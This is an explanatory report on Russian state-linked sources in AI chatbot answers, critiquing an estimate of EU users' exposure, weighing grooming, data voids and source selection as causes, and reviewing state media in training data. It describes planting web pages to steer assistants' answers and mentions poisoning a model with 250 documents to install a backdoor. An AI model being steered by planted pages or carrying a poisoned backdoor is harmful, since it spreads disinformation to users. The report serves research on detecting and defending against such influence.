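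Search may not be the only reason models' answers differ between languages. In *Friend or Foe*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four open-weight models about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The models were built from the same base model and adapted for different language communities. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. So a developer can't assume that a model adapted for a country will resist propaganda aimed at that country.

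### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The audits don't show how many people see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the European Union at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. For each country, the calculation is roughly

answers = people who use chatbots for news × share of interest in Ukraine × questions per visit × 0.18

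The first number is a percentage from a survey of news habits multiplied by the country's population, assuming each user makes one visit a month. Many probably make more, which would make the estimate too low. If the survey covered only adults who use the internet, multiplying by the whole population would push the estimate up.

The share of interest in Ukraine comes from Google Trends, which compares the popularity of search terms, so it depends on which other terms the researchers included. People also may not ask chatbots about the same subjects they search for on Google. The number of questions per visit is an average across all subjects.

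The final factor, 0.18, is the share of answers in ISD's test that cited Russian state-attributed sources. Some of the questions ISD chose favoured Russia, which made such citations more likely. The estimate therefore assumes that ordinary users ask the same mix of questions, and it counts every citation as influence.

Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers a month about Ukraine. Applying rates from other audits to that total shows how much the last factor matters.

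| Rate applied | What it measures | Answers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pravda link used to support a false claim | 28,000 |
| 5% | Support for a false claim | 140,000 |
| 18% | Russian state-attributed source cited | 504,000 |
| 34.6% | Hostile-state source cited, in Russian | 969,000 |

These rates also come from test questions, so none of the rows is a better estimate of real exposure. The figures in the earlier steps may well be too low. The American Sunlight Project's figures imply that about 4% of Germans, or around 3.4 million people, use chatbots for news. Its estimate for Germany then works out to about one answer on Ukraine per user every five months, which seems very low for people who get news from chatbots.

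The project's figure is a rough count of answers that cite Russian state sources. The project calls it a conservative baseline, but some errors raise the count and others lower it, so treating it as a minimum isn't justified. Estimating how many answers mislead people would require records of real conversations, which only the companies have.

### Grooming, data voids and source selection

There are three main explanations for Kremlin-linked sources in AI answers, and each predicts a different pattern. Someone may have published pages to influence models (grooming), reliable pages may be missing (a data void), or assistants may tend to select these sources even when better ones exist.

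| | Grooming | Data void | Source selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions affected | Those the campaign targets | Those with little reliable coverage | Many, including well-covered ones |
| Sites cited | The campaign's own pages | Whatever is available | Often established outlets and institutions |
| Change over time | A rise after the campaign publishes | A fall once reliable coverage appears | Little change until the search system changes |
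| Other countries | Little effect where nobody is targeting | Depends on coverage there | Similar results in the same language |

StratCom's results fit source selection best. Questions in the same language brought up such sources in two countries, exposure did not rise before the election, and most citations were to well-known state institutions. The sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, which a simple data void wouldn't explain. However, a topic can be well documented in Latvian and still have few independent pages in Russian. To test this, a researcher could count the reliable Russian-language pages for each question and check whether the assistant cited them.

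Data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, explain the narrow false claims better. Pravda appeared for obscure questions but not for the three broad ones. NPR cites a working paper by researcher Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

These results don't rule out grooming, because a campaign can target a data void or create one by inventing an event. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that people may create data voids deliberately. Nobody had debunked the most specific Pravda claims in the 2025 study, and a planted page is most likely to influence a model's answers to questions about claims like these. The paper therefore gives good evidence against broad influence by the network, but much weaker evidence about its influence on narrow questions.

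Digi24 reports that, according to ISD, hundreds of English-language sites linked to the Pravda network, and over 80% of the links studied treated it as credible. ISD warned that even critical links could make the network's pages more likely to appear in search results and AI answers. In this case, a deliberate campaign, careless linking and an assistant's choice of sources could all contribute to one answer.

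In Velling's case, comparing an assistant's answers with and without the *Courier*'s page shows whether the page causes it to repeat the accusation. If the accusation also disappears once the prosecutors' letter is online, the page worked only because of the gap in coverage. Neither result would show whether the stranger meant to influence an assistant. Establishing intent would require evidence about the stranger, such as messages, payments or similar pages about other politicians.

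### Resold domains and trained models

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these campaigns used resold domains. The reported plans and operations involve new sites, copies of Wikipedia and sites that look like news outlets. The audits mostly classified sites by who controls them now, so they might have missed how the operators acquired the domains.

There is also no proof that Pravda or the Social Design Agency changed a model through training. NewsGuard's results and most of the later ones come from assistants that could search the web, so they can't show whether a repeated claim came from training or from search. Centrum.cz cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model, but that finding concerned a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, not repeat a political claim.

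The evidence is stronger for ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies, including searches of open training datasets, pretraining experiments, audits of commercial models and a comparison across countries. They conclude that government control of the media already influences models' answers through training data. In two of the audits, commercial models answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues warn that this gives states more reason to control the media in the hope of shaping models, but the effect can occur even if nobody wrote the material with models in mind.

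The audits date from 2023 and 2024. In a later test, Messing, one of the researchers, found that newer models completed phrases from state-coordinated media much more often than older ones did. This shows that the material is still getting into training data, but not that the models' answers reflect its views.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. Among the English-language state media pages, the share from outlets whose governments control the editorial line rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. One possible reason is that independent public broadcasters have blocked more crawlers, which would leave a gap in the training data even where good reporting exists online.

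*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers exclude domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filter Russian-language text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses other views and leaves the state's version over-represented. Filtering by topic deals with both overt state media and covert networks, but it can also remove independent Russian-language reporting on those topics.

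Researchers could test whether Pravda has had a similar effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without, and asking both about the network's claims with search off. They would also need a third model trained on the state media articles that Pravda copied, to tell whether the copies had any effect beyond that of the originals.
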